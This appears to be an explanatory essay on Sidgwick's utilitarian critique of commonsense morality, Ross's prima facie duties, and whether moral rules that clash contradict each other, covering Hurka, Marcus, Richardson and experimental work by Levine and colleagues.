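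Usefulness might also explain why people have these rules. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that the qualities we admire are those that are useful or agreeable to their possessor or to other people. Sidgwick agreed that these qualities include everything commonly called a virtue, and thought usefulness also explained why moral standards vary. People expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and less candour from a diplomat than from most of us. Where there is little commerce, they condemn lending at interest because the lender usually profits from a neighbour's hardship. Aristotle, writing when invasion often threatened the existence of a Greek state, confined the virtue of courage to the dangers of war.

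Sidgwick relied on these matches taken together, since any one of them might be a coincidence. He did not think early peoples had worked out their rules by calculating. The further back he looked, the less he found people connecting morality with general happiness, and he called utilitarianism the "adult and not the germinal form of Morality".

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill had already called the ordinary rules "secondary principles". He thought they record what people have learned about the effects of actions, and that we can rely on them much as sailors rely on an almanac calculated before they left port. In his view, we need to appeal to the first principle, happiness, only when secondary principles conflict. Sidgwick trusted the rules less. He thought the people who developed them had often cared about too few of their fellow creatures, mistaken the causes of their troubles,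 and deferred to rulers and false religions. He also pointed out that Mill had asked philosophers to accept the rules only until they found something better.

Sidgwick also did not want the match to be perfect, because if utilitarianism always gave the same answers as common sense, adopting it would make no practical difference. He wanted to show a natural transition from common sense to utilitarianism, like the change from a craftsman's trained instinct to a technique based on science. To do this, he only had to show that each commonsense rule has some clear tendency to promote happiness, which is a much weaker claim than that no other rule would promote it better.

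This modest aim makes the argument hard to test. Where a moral code did not fit the theory, Sidgwick could say that people had exaggerated a useful feeling, extended it to the wrong cases, or kept it after it had stopped being useful. It is hard to imagine a code that he could not explain in one of these ways. He even used the theory to explain why people condemned unchaste women more harshly than unchaste men. He admitted that by ordinary moral standards the man was often guiltier, and said that only society's greater interest in women's chastity could justify the difference. Most readers now would call it unjust. If we can find a use even for a rule that people were right to give up, then finding one for the rule about promises is weak evidence that its usefulness makes it binding.

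### Some consequences, or only consequences?

Hurka objects that Sidgwick often observed that people take some account of consequences and concluded that they judge by consequences alone. But someone who thinks that promises have weight of their own, and that enough good can outweigh them, also has to look at consequences to see whether there is enough. This person differs from a utilitarian in requiring more good to justify breaking a promise.

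Lying to an invalid is one of Hurka's test cases. Sidgwick had judged such lies by weighing their good against the damage to trust. Hurka replies that people permit the lie only when the good it does is much greater than the harm. Suppose that a lie would leave a patient a little more cheerful this evening, and that this benefit just exceeds any harm. Someone who only weighs good against harm has to recommend the lie, while most people would probably want a better reason for deceiving a sick man.

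His other case concerns compensation. Sidgwick called the duty to make up for harm we have done a "simple deduction" from the maxim of benevolence, because we can come close to obeying the maxim by restoring the happiness we took away. Hurka asks what follows if this is the whole explanation. Suppose I have broken my neighbour's window and have just enough money either to mend it or to do a stranger exactly as much good. If my duty is only to put back the happiness I have removed from the world, it doesn't matter which I choose. But people think the neighbour comes first, even if the stranger would gain somewhat more, though not if the money could save the stranger's life. So the neighbour's claim has some weight, though limited, beyond the good that mending the window would do.

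The maxim Sidgwick stated, which "forbids us to do harm to our fellow-creatures", does give the neighbour priority, since I harmed him and not the stranger. But it isn't the utilitarian principle, which treats harm I have done and benefits I have failed to give as equally important if they make the same difference to happiness. The duty to compensate follows easily from a rule against harming people, but that is one of the rules Sidgwick was trying to explain.

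Ross preferred keeping a promise to doing an equal good for someone else, and this example separates the two views in the same way. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, thinks it shows that many people feel breaking a promise counts against an act apart from its effects. A utilitarian can also keep the promise when the goods are exactly equal, so Ross also imagined a case in which keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it 1,001. A utilitarian would then have to break the promise, but Ross thought so small a difference could not make this right.

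Hurka finds Sidgwick's explanation least convincing for the duty not to harm. Sidgwick could find no principle except the utilitarian one for deciding when we may hurt some people to benefit others. Yet most people would not allow killing one innocent person to save just a few others. They may allow it to save a million, which again suggests that they give the duty great weight but don't treat it as absolute. Like Sidgwick, Hurka relies on his own sense of what people think, but his argument requires only that people demand more than a bare surplus of good before they break a rule.

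### The usefulness of being reluctant

A consequentialist can answer that this reluctance is itself useful, and Sidgwick's arguments support this reply. A broken promise harms the person who relied on it and shakes the confidence of everyone who hears about it. For this reason he thought that in ordinary cases hardly any advantage could make up for the harm of breaking a definite promise. Similarly, he said the general habit of telling the truth is so valuable that even strong reasons for a particular lie may not be enough. People also make mistakes, often in their own favour, so a man who broke his word whenever he calculated a slight gain would break it many times when there was none.

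The same reply covers compensation. If careless people could send their money to any stranger they judged a little needier, victims could never count on getting their windows mended, and everybody would have less reason to be careful. This is a good argument, but it is no longer a simple deduction, because it depends on how people would behave under a general practice of compensating victims. Sidgwick had appealed only to restoring the happiness a particular person had lost.

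Ross's case is harder for the consequentialist, because he stipulated that the totals already include every effect, including the damage to trust. The consequentialist then has to say that our judgment is shaped by a habit that is useful in general but not in this case. That may well be true, and it would explain why the promise seems binding to us. But it would also mean that we are mistaken, whereas Sidgwick had hoped to show people that they were already utilitarians. Someone who still sides with Ross after thinking about the case is not a utilitarian on this point.

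Brad Hooker (2000), in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality*, argues that commonsense principles are more appealing as "pro tanto" considerations, which count for or against an act without settling what to do, than as final demands. This favours Ross's way of stating the rules. But Hooker also asks which version of utilitarianism follows from Sidgwick's arguments, and the answer affects how damaging Ross's example is. An act utilitarian judges each act by its own outcome, while a rule consequentialist such as Hooker judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. Those rules would probably forbid breaking promises for tiny gains, so a rule consequentialist can agree with Ross about the 1,000 and 1,001 units. They would still disagree about the reason, since Ross thought that having given one's word matters in itself.

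Act utilitarians also accept the use of rules. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), and according to Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, they concede that people should use rules to make moral decisions. So we can't tell whether someone is a utilitarian just by watching how they make decisions.

Alan Donagan, a philosopher sympathetic to Whewell, claimed that Sidgwick reasoned as Whewell would have, not as a utilitarian, when he resigned his fellowship over the religious test. Hooker replies that Sidgwick's kind of utilitarianism encouraged people to think in non-utilitarian terms, and that the resignation seems to have been a success by utilitarian standards. Donagan could accept both points and still be right about how Sidgwick made his decision.

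### Do the rules need a single explanation?

Sidgwick complained that even a perfectly fitted code might be an "accidental aggregate of precepts." This complaint does not depend on the rules conflicting or failing to cover some cases. When he first made it, he left open whether the deeper principle that would answer it concerned consequences or something else, and whether there might be more than one.

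De Lazari-Radek and Singer make the same complaint about Ross's list of duties. Crisp answers that a defender of common sense could reflect as deeply as Sidgwick did and conclude that there are several basic principles, as he thinks Ross did. He also doubts that utilitarians have only one. It would be absurd to maximize pleasure and ignore pain, he argues, so even a utilitarian who cares only about pleasant and unpleasant feelings has two principles, and he sees no great difference between two and Ross's seven. A utilitarian would reply that pleasure and pain lie on a single scale, like credit and debt. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether we can measure them against each other, and Sidgwick admitted that we do this only roughly.

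It is reasonable to want a common explanation, and finding one would help people understand their duties better, but wanting one is no evidence that it exists. Crisp quotes a fair test from the political philosopher John Rawls, who says that a critic can refute someone who believes in several basic principles only by producing the criteria that account for the weights we give them. The principle of utility does produce weights, but if people judge the cases of the neighbour's window and Ross's promise as Hurka and Ross say they do, it gives the wrong weights for both when applied case by case.

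How much this matters to Sidgwick depends on what he was trying to prove, and Skelton reports that scholars disagree about that. Rawls thought Sidgwick justified utilitarianism entirely by showing that it explains and fits common sense better than its rivals do. On that reading, cases where utilitarianism doesn't fit common sense damage his whole theory. Singer thinks Sidgwick rested utilitarianism on independent intuitions. The survey of ordinary rules would then serve to persuade people who start from common sense, and a utilitarian could lose that argument without giving up utilitarianism.

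### How people decide when a rule may be broken

Evidence about ordinary people can help if we distinguish three claims: that people think about consequences when they judge, that they have their rules because the rules were useful, and that consequences are what make acts right. According to Sidgwick, Adam Smith accepted that the qualities we approve of are useful but denied that their usefulness is the main reason we approve of them. Smith could be right even if every rule on Sidgwick's list promotes happiness.

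An experimenter can test what people's moral judgments depend on by holding the outcomes fixed and changing something else, such as whether anyone made a promise, or by changing who would find out. If people demand as large a gain for breaking a secret promise to a dead man as for breaking a public one, they can't just be weighing the damage to trust. Such a result could show that Sidgwick was wrong about what people already accept, but it couldn't show what makes acts right.

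In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues described people who fish in the same waters and a new hook that catches many more fish. One person using it would do no harm, but the stock would collapse if many people did. The researchers varied how many others wanted to use the hook, and participants objected more to one person using it when many others wanted to. Someone judging only by the effects of a single hook has no reason to consider how many others want one, and neither does someone applying a fixed rule, since no rule about the hook existed. The participants seem to have asked what would happen if everybody who wanted to use the hook felt free to. The researchers found a comparable pattern in children.

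This is reasoning about outcomes, but they are the imagined outcomes of a general practice. When Sidgwick defended some lies, he asked how many people would actually do the same, whereas the participants paid attention to how many would like to.

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Edmond Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge cases of cutting in line in several settings, including a deli and an airport, and varied the reason for cutting. They also asked how each case would affect the person who cut in and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that position did the same. Participants judged cutting in line acceptable in some cases but not others, depending on the circumstances.

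Such judgments are hard to interpret because several explanations can support the same verdict. Suppose someone walks to the front of a deli queue to pick up a spoon. The outcome is good, since he delays the others by almost nothing. He doesn't defeat the purpose of the queue, which is to decide who gets served next, because he isn't asking for service. The people waiting would probably agree if he asked them. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs cases where they lead to different verdicts, such as a busy man who would gain more from ten saved minutes than everyone behind him would lose, but who offers them nothing in return.

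In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that following rules and comparing outcomes are both shortcuts to agreement. Contractualism is the view that moral judgments should follow what people would agree to. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate, but that takes too much time and effort. People can instead reuse a standard they have already settled on, or imagine how the negotiation would go. "Resource-rational" means that they weigh the effort of thinking and negotiating against the benefit of a better agreement. When circumstances change and a rule no longer serves the people who live under it, they revise it or make an exception.

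This theory explains much of the evidence Sidgwick collected. People probably wouldn't agree to keep promises made under threat, and they would want an exception to a rule when following it would be disastrous. The theory could also explain Hurka's compensation case. Anyone might break a window or have one broken, so people have reason to agree that compensating victims comes first, and to set that rule aside when somebody's life is at stake. Hurka's case is therefore evidence against weighing outcomes one act at a time, but it can't be used to decide between Ross, a rule consequentialist and a contractualist.

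Contractualists and utilitarians do disagree about some cases, because an arrangement that benefits everyone may not produce the greatest total benefit. Levine and colleagues imagine two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gets nothing and has no reason to agree. In John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. If the first person gets *x* tokens, the product is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 5. They then receive $5 and $10, a total of only $15, but Levine and colleagues think most people would find this split fairer.

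They are probably right, though a person who believed in equal shares would also hand out five tokens each. Unequal bargaining positions make a better test. If one person will go hungry without a deal and the other will hardly notice, Nash's solution gives the hungry person less. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people dividing resources together reached roughly the divisions the theory predicts and considered them fair. But they acknowledge that many of us think people with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. A utilitarian can more easily explain why a hungry person with nothing to offer should be fed, since hunger is just as bad for someone who cannot bargain.

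## Does a clash between two duties show that the rules contradict each other?

If a promise has some force apart from the good it does, as Ross and Hurka believe, then someone can have both a duty to keep it and a duty to do something incompatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells an early example from Plato. Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates replies that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is no longer in his right mind. The borrower still has a duty to return the weapon, but he also has a duty to keep it out of dangerous hands, and he can't do both.

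According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crucial features of a moral dilemma are that a person is morally required to do each of two acts, can do either one, and cannot do both. Many hard choices are not dilemmas in this sense. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) gives the example of choosing among equally needy people when we can't help them all and none of them has a particular claim on us. Failing to benefit someone is not always wrong, so a person who helps one of them has not necessarily wronged the rest.

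In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, McConnell (1978) noted that philosophers had recently begun to argue that genuine dilemmas exist. Many moral theorists had denied this, partly because they thought a theory that allows dilemmas must be inconsistent.

### Deriving the contradiction

Let A be keeping the appointment with the friend and B be helping the people hurt in the accident. The argument has five steps:

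1. I ought to do A.
2. I ought to do B.
3. I cannot do both A and B.
4. If I ought to do A and I ought to do B, then I ought to do both.
5. If I ought to do something, then I can do it.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 imply that I ought to do both. Step 5 then implies that I can do both, which contradicts step 3. Since step 3 is just a fact about the situation, anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to reject one of the other steps.

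Step 5 is the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually credit to Kant and which Ross accepted. Philip Stratton-Lake, who edited Ross's book, raises a doubt about it. Suppose I promise to meet you in another town and then deliberately miss the only train. If my obligation ends as soon as I can't fulfil it, I seem to have got out of it by behaving badly. Crisp, in *The Right and the Morally Good*, answers that people can still criticize me for what I did earlier, because I ought to have kept the promise and could have. This seems a good answer, and the doubt would not help much in the roadside case anyway, because the man there can still keep his appointment if he doesn't help.

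The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected step 4. Taking a job in Oslo can be desirable, and so can taking a job in Lima, even if taking both is not. Perhaps "ought" works the same way. Rejecting the step blocks this derivation, but the man still has two full obligations and no advice about which to fulfill.

It also leaves another way to derive a contradiction, which doesn't use step 4 or step 5. Suppose whenever I ought to do one thing, I ought not to do anything that rules it out. Helping the victims rules out keeping the appointment, so if I ought to help them, I ought not to keep it. But by step 1 I ought to keep it, and most people think no act can be both required and forbidden.

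Someone could question the principle that carries the obligation from one act to another. A more general version is that if I ought to do something, I ought to do whatever necessarily goes with doing it. The legal philosopher Alf Ross (a different Ross) noticed that this has an odd result. Anyone who posts a letter has posted it or burned it, so if I ought to post a letter, I ought to post it or burn it. This is strange, although it isn't a contradiction, and philosophers have built systems of logic that avoid it. But the narrower principle, about one act ruling out another, seems much more natural, and a defender of ordinary morality would do better not to depend on rejecting it.

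The remaining option is to reject step 1 or step 2, and Ross described two simple ways to do this. Kant thought that duties such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth never give way to duties such as relieving distress. On that view step 2 is false, and the man should walk past the accident to be on time. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall thought there was only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. On their view step 1 is false if helping does more good, and the promise matters only through its effects. Each view is consistent, but Ross thought neither fits what we really think about promises.

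### Ross's prima facie duties

Ross's solution depends on prima facie duty, a duty that holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this the most innovative element of his theory. Ross defined it as a characteristic an act has because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise. Such an act would be our actual duty, or "duty proper", if it were not also of another kind that matters morally. Keeping the appointment fulfils a promise, which counts in its favour, but it also leaves injured people without help, which counts against it. Whether it is the man's duty proper depends on everything about it that matters morally.

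Ross apologized for the term "prima facie duty". "Prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be mistaken, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. "Duty" is misleading too, since a prima facie duty is not strictly a duty. His Oxford colleague H. A. Prichard had suggested "claim", but Ross thought this word wrongly took the viewpoint of the person who is owed something rather than the person who owes it. It also fitted badly with the duty to improve one's own character, because a person's character can't have a claim on that person.

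He offered a list, which he thought might be incomplete:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make by entering a conversation;
- reparation: making up for wrongs we have done;
- gratitude: returning services that others have done us;
- justice: preventing or correcting distributions of happiness that do not match what people deserve;
- beneficence: making other people more virtuous, more intelligent or happier;
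- self-improvement: making ourselves more virtuous or more intelligent;
- non-maleficence: not injuring others.

Ross complained that on Moore's theory, other people matter to me morally only as people my actions might benefit. But they may also be people I have made promises to, or my creditors, children or friends, and he thought each of these relationships created a separate duty.

Ross's distinction shows that "ought" has two meanings in the five steps. If it refers to prima facie duties, steps 1 and 2 are true, but step 4 has no support, because a prima facie duty is a characteristic of an act and no possible act would both keep the appointment and help the victims. If "ought" refers to duty proper, one of the first two steps is false, in this case step 1. The argument seems to work only because we accept the first two steps in one sense and the last two in the other. The second route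 to a contradiction fails for the same reason.

Ross compared prima facie duties to the forces acting on a body. Each force tends to move the body in a certain direction, but the body's actual movement depends on all the forces together. Many philosophers now describe practical reasons in general this way. According to *Duty and Deontology* (2024), being hungry gives me a reason to eat and being tired gives me a reason to sleep, and combining such reasons sometimes results in an obligation, as when the reasons for keeping a promise defeat the reasons against.

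The two duties might also be exactly equal. In the chapter Crisp comments on, Ross allowed that I may have a duty to do one of a set of acts without having a duty to do any particular one. If I have made equally important promises to two people and can keep only one, I ought to keep one or the other, but I have no duty to keep either one in particular.

None of this settles which of the man's duties is stronger. Ross thought the man should study the situation as fully as he can until he forms a considered opinion, which Ross said is never more than an opinion. According to *Prichard on Moral Obligation* (2014), Ross probably took this view from Prichard, who believed that no rules decide between conflicting duties and that we can only judge directly which is stronger. Ross did offer some rough guidance. He thought keeping a promise normally comes before doing good, and gives way only when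 the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. He also thought the duty not to injure people is more binding than the duty to help them, so in general we may not kill one person to keep another alive, or steal to give to the poor.

So people can accept both the rule about promises and the rule about helping without contradicting themselves. This doesn't show that all commonsense judgments are consistent, and Derek Parfit and Michael Huemer have argued that some of them conflict in ways that weighing cannot remove.

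### What an outweighed duty leaves behind

Ross needed to show that the duty to keep the promise still exists when helping the victims is more important. Otherwise we might as well say that promises have an exception for accidents, and that the man who stops to help has no duty to his friend. As Hurka explains, Ross's evidence was that the man should afterwards feel "compunction" about breaking his promise, even if he should not feel guilty, and that he may owe his friend some compensation.

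We can test this evidence by changing the case. Suppose the man was only on his way to have coffee by himself. He would miss his coffee by stopping, but he would owe nobody an explanation. Now suppose he had promised to meet someone who had tricked him into it with a serious lie. Most people would think the promise didn't bind him, so he would owe nothing for staying away. When he has made an honest promise to a friend, he should at least telephone. The three cases suggest a real difference between a duty that never existed, one that has been cancelled and one that has given way to another duty.

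The evidence is weaker than it may look. A person can regret an event without having had any duty to prevent it. A driver who could not have avoided hitting a dog, for example, will usually feel terrible. Compensation is better evidence, but it has another possible explanation. Perhaps what we promise is to turn up or, failing that, to explain ourselves and make it up to the other person. The man who telephones would then be doing part of what he promised. A utilitarian can also point out that it is useful for people to make amends even when they had a good excuse.

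Some philosophers have drawn the much stronger conclusion from the same feelings that a person who faces a dilemma does wrong whatever he does. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* denies that this follows. If the man was right to break his promise, he might owe an apology, but he has not done wrong. This agrees with Ross and fits how people treat one another. A friend who hears about the accident may accept an apology for the wasted hour, but it would be strange for him to forgive the man for acting wrongly.

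### Rules that could all be obeyed

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that some dilemmas are real, so that both obligations remain, but denied that this makes a moral code inconsistent. Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if they could all be true together, even if some are false. Marcus similarly defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there.

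Marcus illustrated her definition of consistency with a card game in which two players each turn over a card at the same time. One rule is that black cards beat red cards, and another is that high cards beat low ones. If one player turns over a red ace and the other a black two, the rules give opposite results. But the cards might come up in an order in which every black card that meets a red one is at least as high. The players could then finish the game without the rules conflicting, so by Marcus's definition the rules are consistent. "Keep your promises" and "help people who are badly hurt" are consistent in the same way, because there could be a world in which nobody came across an accident on the way to an appointment.

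This definition is easy to meet. Read strictly, it even makes "always help accident victims" consistent with "never help accident victims", because nobody would break either rule in a world without accidents. Marcus was right that a clash doesn't prove a logical contradiction in the rules, but the rules of the card game still don't determine who wins when the players turn over a red ace and a black two.

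Her account does have a practical use. If we regard clashes as unfortunate circumstances, we have a reason to avoid them, and Marcus thought that people should arrange their lives and institutions to make them less frequent. For example, keeping a diary would help someone who keeps promising to be in two places at once more than a theory of which promise is weightier. According to the paper's summary on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, she also thought guilt could be appropriate even in a dilemma. On her view, guilt can lead people to take more care next time. Ross would have called the same feeling compunction if the person had done the right thing, but the difference hardly matters for this purpose.

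### Did Sidgwick attack the wrong view?

Ross published his account thirty years after Sidgwick's death. Several critics think Sidgwick's case against commonsense morality fails because he lacked the idea of a prima facie duty, or made too little of it. Hurka reports that this was the main objection of C. D. Broad, a later Cambridge philosopher, who thought Sidgwick ascribed an extreme deontology to common sense and then criticized it. David Phillips made a similar objection in *Sidgwickian Ethics* (2011), and Hurka has developed it in the most detail.

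Hurka distinguishes absolute deontology, whose rules hold whatever the consequences, from moderate deontology, whose rules can be outweighed when enough is at stake. He finds that Sidgwick often described only the absolute kind, giving as examples speaking the truth without regard to consequences and doing justice "though the sky should fall". Rashdall likewise stated the rule about truth as "Do not lie under any circumstances whatever". Hardly anyone believes these principles, so showing that they have unacceptable results does not discredit what most people believe.

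Hurka finds the same mistake in Sidgwick's demand that rules be qualified whenever they collide. If the rules state prima facie duties, they can collide without contradicting each other, so they don't need to be qualified. Hurka concludes that the collisions show at most that the rules are unclear, so Sidgwick could not also use them to show that the rules are inconsistent.

The dispute continues, and Phillips was the commentator on Paytas's 2018 talk, *Sidgwick's Critique of Deontology: Scrupulous Fairness or Serpent-Windings?* Sidgwick's defenders reply that logical contradiction was never his only worry. In setting out the case for utilitarianism, he wrote that commonsense duties are liable to conflict and that we need "some higher principle to decide the issue". We still need one if we call the duties prima facie, because we then have to work out which duty is weightier instead of finding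 the right exception to an absolute rule. If we have no principle for doing either, Ross has removed the contradiction but left us with the same decision.

This seems right about what Sidgwick wanted, and it narrows the disagreement a good deal. Hurka accepts that pluralists, who believe in several basic duties, have no precise rules for weighing them, but he denies that this is a serious fault. Critics and defenders therefore disagree mainly about how much guidance a moral view has to give.

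Defenders also think that the lack of guidance should make us less sure of the rules themselves. If a moralist says he is certain that promises ought to be kept, but has no idea what to do whenever a case becomes complicated, we might wonder whether he has learned a basic moral truth or only a useful rule of thumb. This argument has some force against a moralist who is nearly always at a loss, but less against Ross, who knew what to do at the accident. Someone can also be certain of two duties without knowing which is weightier, just as I can be certain that two stones are both heavy without being able to tell, by lifting them, which is heavier.

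### Unsettled truths and unknown truths

Hurka distinguishes two reasons why we may be unable to say which duty is stronger. In what he calls metaphysical indeterminacy, the truth is unsettled, so neither duty outweighs the other and they are not exactly equal either. In what he calls epistemic indeterminacy, there is a truth about which duty is stronger, but we can't find it out.

He thinks a pluralist can accept either possibility. If the moral truth is unsettled, a theory that leaves it unsettled is accurate. If the truth is settled but hidden, our ignorance of it is no more surprising than our ignorance of many truths in mathematics. Ross took the second view. He thought one duty always has a precise weight relative to another, though we often can't detect it, and he called a right act a "fortunate act" because we do what is right partly by good luck.

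These replies defend pluralism as an account of what is true, but they are less help to a person who has to act. Hurka says that we might object to a view with gaps if we thought of morality as a device for making decisions we could not otherwise make. He answers that deontologists do not think of it that way, and neither did Sidgwick. But someone who believes in objective moral truth can still want to know what to do, and a precise truth that nobody can discover is no more useful to them in deciding than no truth at all.

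The distinction does affect what it makes sense to do before then. If Malory could find out whether Sam's burst pipes outweigh the promise to take Chris shopping, it would be worth asking more questions or consulting a wise friend. If the truth is unsettled, no inquiry will show which duty is weightier, and Malory may as well just choose. People usually can't tell which of these situations they are in.

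The discussion so far concerns weight indeterminacy, where two rules plainly apply. Hurka admits that Ross did much less to answer Sidgwick's complaint about boundary vagueness, where it is unclear whether a single rule applies. Ross stated his duties in the same loose way that Sidgwick had found unsatisfactory. They leave unclear exactly which promises we ought to keep and how harming people differs from failing to help them.

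Hurka thinks this vagueness is the more serious of the two for Ross, because Ross claimed that the duties themselves are self-evident but never claimed this about their relative weights. Sidgwick had argued that if we can see that a principle is true, we should also be able to see where it stops. Mathematicians who know a truth generally know exactly what it is. If it is self-evident that harming is wrong, we might expect it to be self-evident what harming is, yet philosophers have argued about this for decades using trolley cases. Most people who would let a driver turn a trolley away from five people and toward one on a side track are much less sure when that track loops back to the main line, so that the one person's body is what stops the trolley from reaching the five.

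Ross did try to answer the complaint in the case of promises, after W. A. Pickard-Cambridge raised a series of awkward examples. Crisp describes him as appealing to the spirit of a promise rather than its letter. Ross held that a promise comes with conditions that both parties accept, often tacitly. If both assumed that circumstances would not change radically, the promise lapses if such a change occurs. But people may disagree about what counts as tacit acceptance. In one of Ross's cases, a person would have accepted a condition if the other had mentioned it. Hurka notes that some will deny that this is enough, since the person never actually accepted it. This leaves us close to where Sidgwick did, because making the rule more exact has reduced agreement about it.

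One could reply that people use concepts correctly without being able to define them. A child can pick out games without knowing what all games have in common, and perhaps we can pick out binding promises in the same way. Hurka considers this reply and finds it insufficient. With a promise to a dead man, we don't know whether the promise binds, and we also can't state the rule we are following.

The pluralist could instead accept that the duties have vague boundaries. A duty would clearly apply in core cases, such as a promise that both parties understood in the same way and whose conditions all hold, but in peripheral cases nobody could say whether it applies. This abandons the claim that moral rules are as exact as mathematical axioms, which is a serious loss for a philosopher with Whewell's ambitions. It does not affect someone who has promised to return a book on Friday, because that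 is a core case.

### Does utilitarianism do better?

Critics charged that Ross had no principle for ranking duties, and he replied that his opponents were in the same position. Moore thought that knowledge and pleasure are both good, but when he had to choose which to produce, he could only give his opinion about which was better. Ross saw no advantage in this over giving an opinion about which of two duties is more urgent. A utilitarian who counts only happiness avoids the choice between knowledge and pleasure but still faces others.

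One question for utilitarians is whether to aim at the greatest total happiness or the greatest average. Suppose a government can choose between a future population of 10 million people, each with 8 units of happiness, and one of 15 million, each with 6. The smaller population has the higher average, but the larger has the higher total, 90 million units against 80 million. Sidgwick noticed the question and chose the total, but Hurka thinks it isn't obvious which is right. In *Utilitarianism*, John Q (2026) defines the view as maximizing "some aggregate function" of individual happiness or wellbeing, which is broad enough to cover both.

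The instruction to maximize happiness also does not settle how to distribute a given total. Two people with 10 units each have the same total and average as one person with 19 and another with 1. Sidgwick saw that utilitarians needed a further principle here, and thought most of them had adopted equality, but he did not derive equality from the principle of maximizing.

Utilitarians also have to compare pleasures. Sidgwick admitted that even when he compared two of his own pleasures of the same kind, he could get clear results "only to a very limited extent". He found it harder to compare different kinds of pleasure, and harder still to compare the pleasures of different people. He also examined and rejected proposals by Herbert Spencer and others for measuring pleasure scientifically.

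Even a perfect measure of how intense pleasures are would not settle every choice, because we would still need to know how much value the intensity adds. Sidgwick assumed that a pleasure twice as intense is twice as good. Hurka mentions that Moore, McTaggart and Broad were open to a different view, on which each increase in intensity adds less value than the one before. Suppose we can give one person a pleasure of intensity 10 or two people pleasures of intensity 4 each. On Sidgwick's assumption, the single pleasure is better, by 10 to 8. If the value of a pleasure were instead the square root of its intensity, the two smaller pleasures would be better, by 4 to about 3.2.

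Phillips thinks Sidgwick was therefore unfair. Sidgwick demanded that commonsense rules give definite verdicts in every case, but accepted his own first principles while saying they were too abstract to settle any particular case by themselves. Skelton (2013), in *Sidgwick's Argument for Utilitarianism and his Moral Epistemology*, calls this a strong argument and looks for a reply. Sidgwick might say that a principle need not give verdicts directly if it leads to a method that does. The axiom that one person's good matters no more than another's doesn't settle what I should do this afternoon. But together with other arguments it leads to utilitarianism, which can in principle rank everything I might do, whereas "Keep your promises" does not lead to any such method.

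Skelton has two worries about this reply. The first is that utilitarianism may not give definite verdicts either, since we can't work out all the long-term effects of our acts. The second is that Sidgwick needed to show that common sense has no means of repairing its own defects, and he could not do so without saying more clearly what belongs to common sense.

Defenders answer the first worry by distinguishing doubts about facts from doubts about morality. A utilitarian who can't decide which of two charities will relieve more suffering knows what he is looking for but lacks the evidence. A pluralist who can't decide between keeping a promise and helping flood victims may know every fact about both and still not know which to choose. Skelton suggests that Sidgwick could therefore call the utilitarian's problems more tractable, since investigators in other fields also have to gather evidence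 and correct for bias. Defenders add that pluralists also believe in a duty of beneficence, which requires them to know what counts as doing the most good, so they have all the utilitarian's doubts as well as their own.

Hurka asks why the source of the doubt should matter. If we can't tell what to do, he argues, it makes no difference whether the knowledge we lack is factual or moral. But the source can matter, because factual doubts at least show us what to investigate, and sometimes we can investigate it. Still, the defenders claim only that *most* of the utilitarian's doubts are factual. The others are large ones, such as whether to maximize total or average utility, which no empirical evidence can settle.

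Pluralists also don't always have more to be uncertain about in practice than utilitarians do. If I have promised to return a book, the promise normally settles whether I should return it. Although beneficence is also on the pluralist's list of duties, I don't have to ask whether a stranger would enjoy the book more. A utilitarian who decides case by case does have to ask. He can avoid the question by following the ordinary rule about promises, as Sidgwick advised, but then he is relying on commonsense morality for guidance.

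### Specifying instead of weighing

The American philosopher Henry Richardson thought that people could often resolve a clash without weighing the duties against each other. In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), he objected that someone who says one duty outweighs another gives nobody else a way to check the judgment. Deducing the answer from exact rules would avoid this problem, but our rules are rarely exact enough. Richardson proposed specification instead, which means stating more exactly what one of the rules requires until the clash disappears.

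To specify a rule, we add clauses about who should do what, when, how or to whom. The new rule must be a narrower version of the old one, so that anyone who follows it also follows the original. We choose among possible versions by asking which fits best with our other beliefs, including our reasons for having the rule. Richardson thought the resulting rules would hold for the most part, but that we might have to specify them again when a new case came up.

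Malory's choice between taking Chris shopping and helping Sam with the burst pipes shows how the two methods differ. If Malory weighs the duties, it matters how firm the promise to Chris was, how badly Chris needs food, how fast the water is rising and whether Sam could get a plumber. Malory then decides that Sam's need is greater, goes to Sam's house, and owes Chris an apology and another trip to the shops.

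Malory might specify the rule about promises as "Keep a promise of routine help at the agreed time, except when a friend urgently needs you and the other person can easily wait." The rule no longer requires Malory to go shopping at the agreed time, so it no longer conflicts with helping Sam. The exception needs both conditions, because if it applied whenever Chris could easily wait, it would release Malory from the promise even without the flood.

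But Malory had to decide what to put in the rule. The obvious reason why urgent need releases someone from a promise of routine help, while a friend's boredom does not, is that a flooded house is worse than a late shopping trip and a dull afternoon isn't. We can test whether the rule depends on this comparison by changing only the stakes. If Chris needs insulin today instead of groceries, Malory would want a rule that requires the trip, at least if nobody else can fetch the insulin. If the leak is only a slow drip, Malory should probably go shopping after all. When the best wording changes each time the stakes do, Malory is weighing the stakes before writing the rule.

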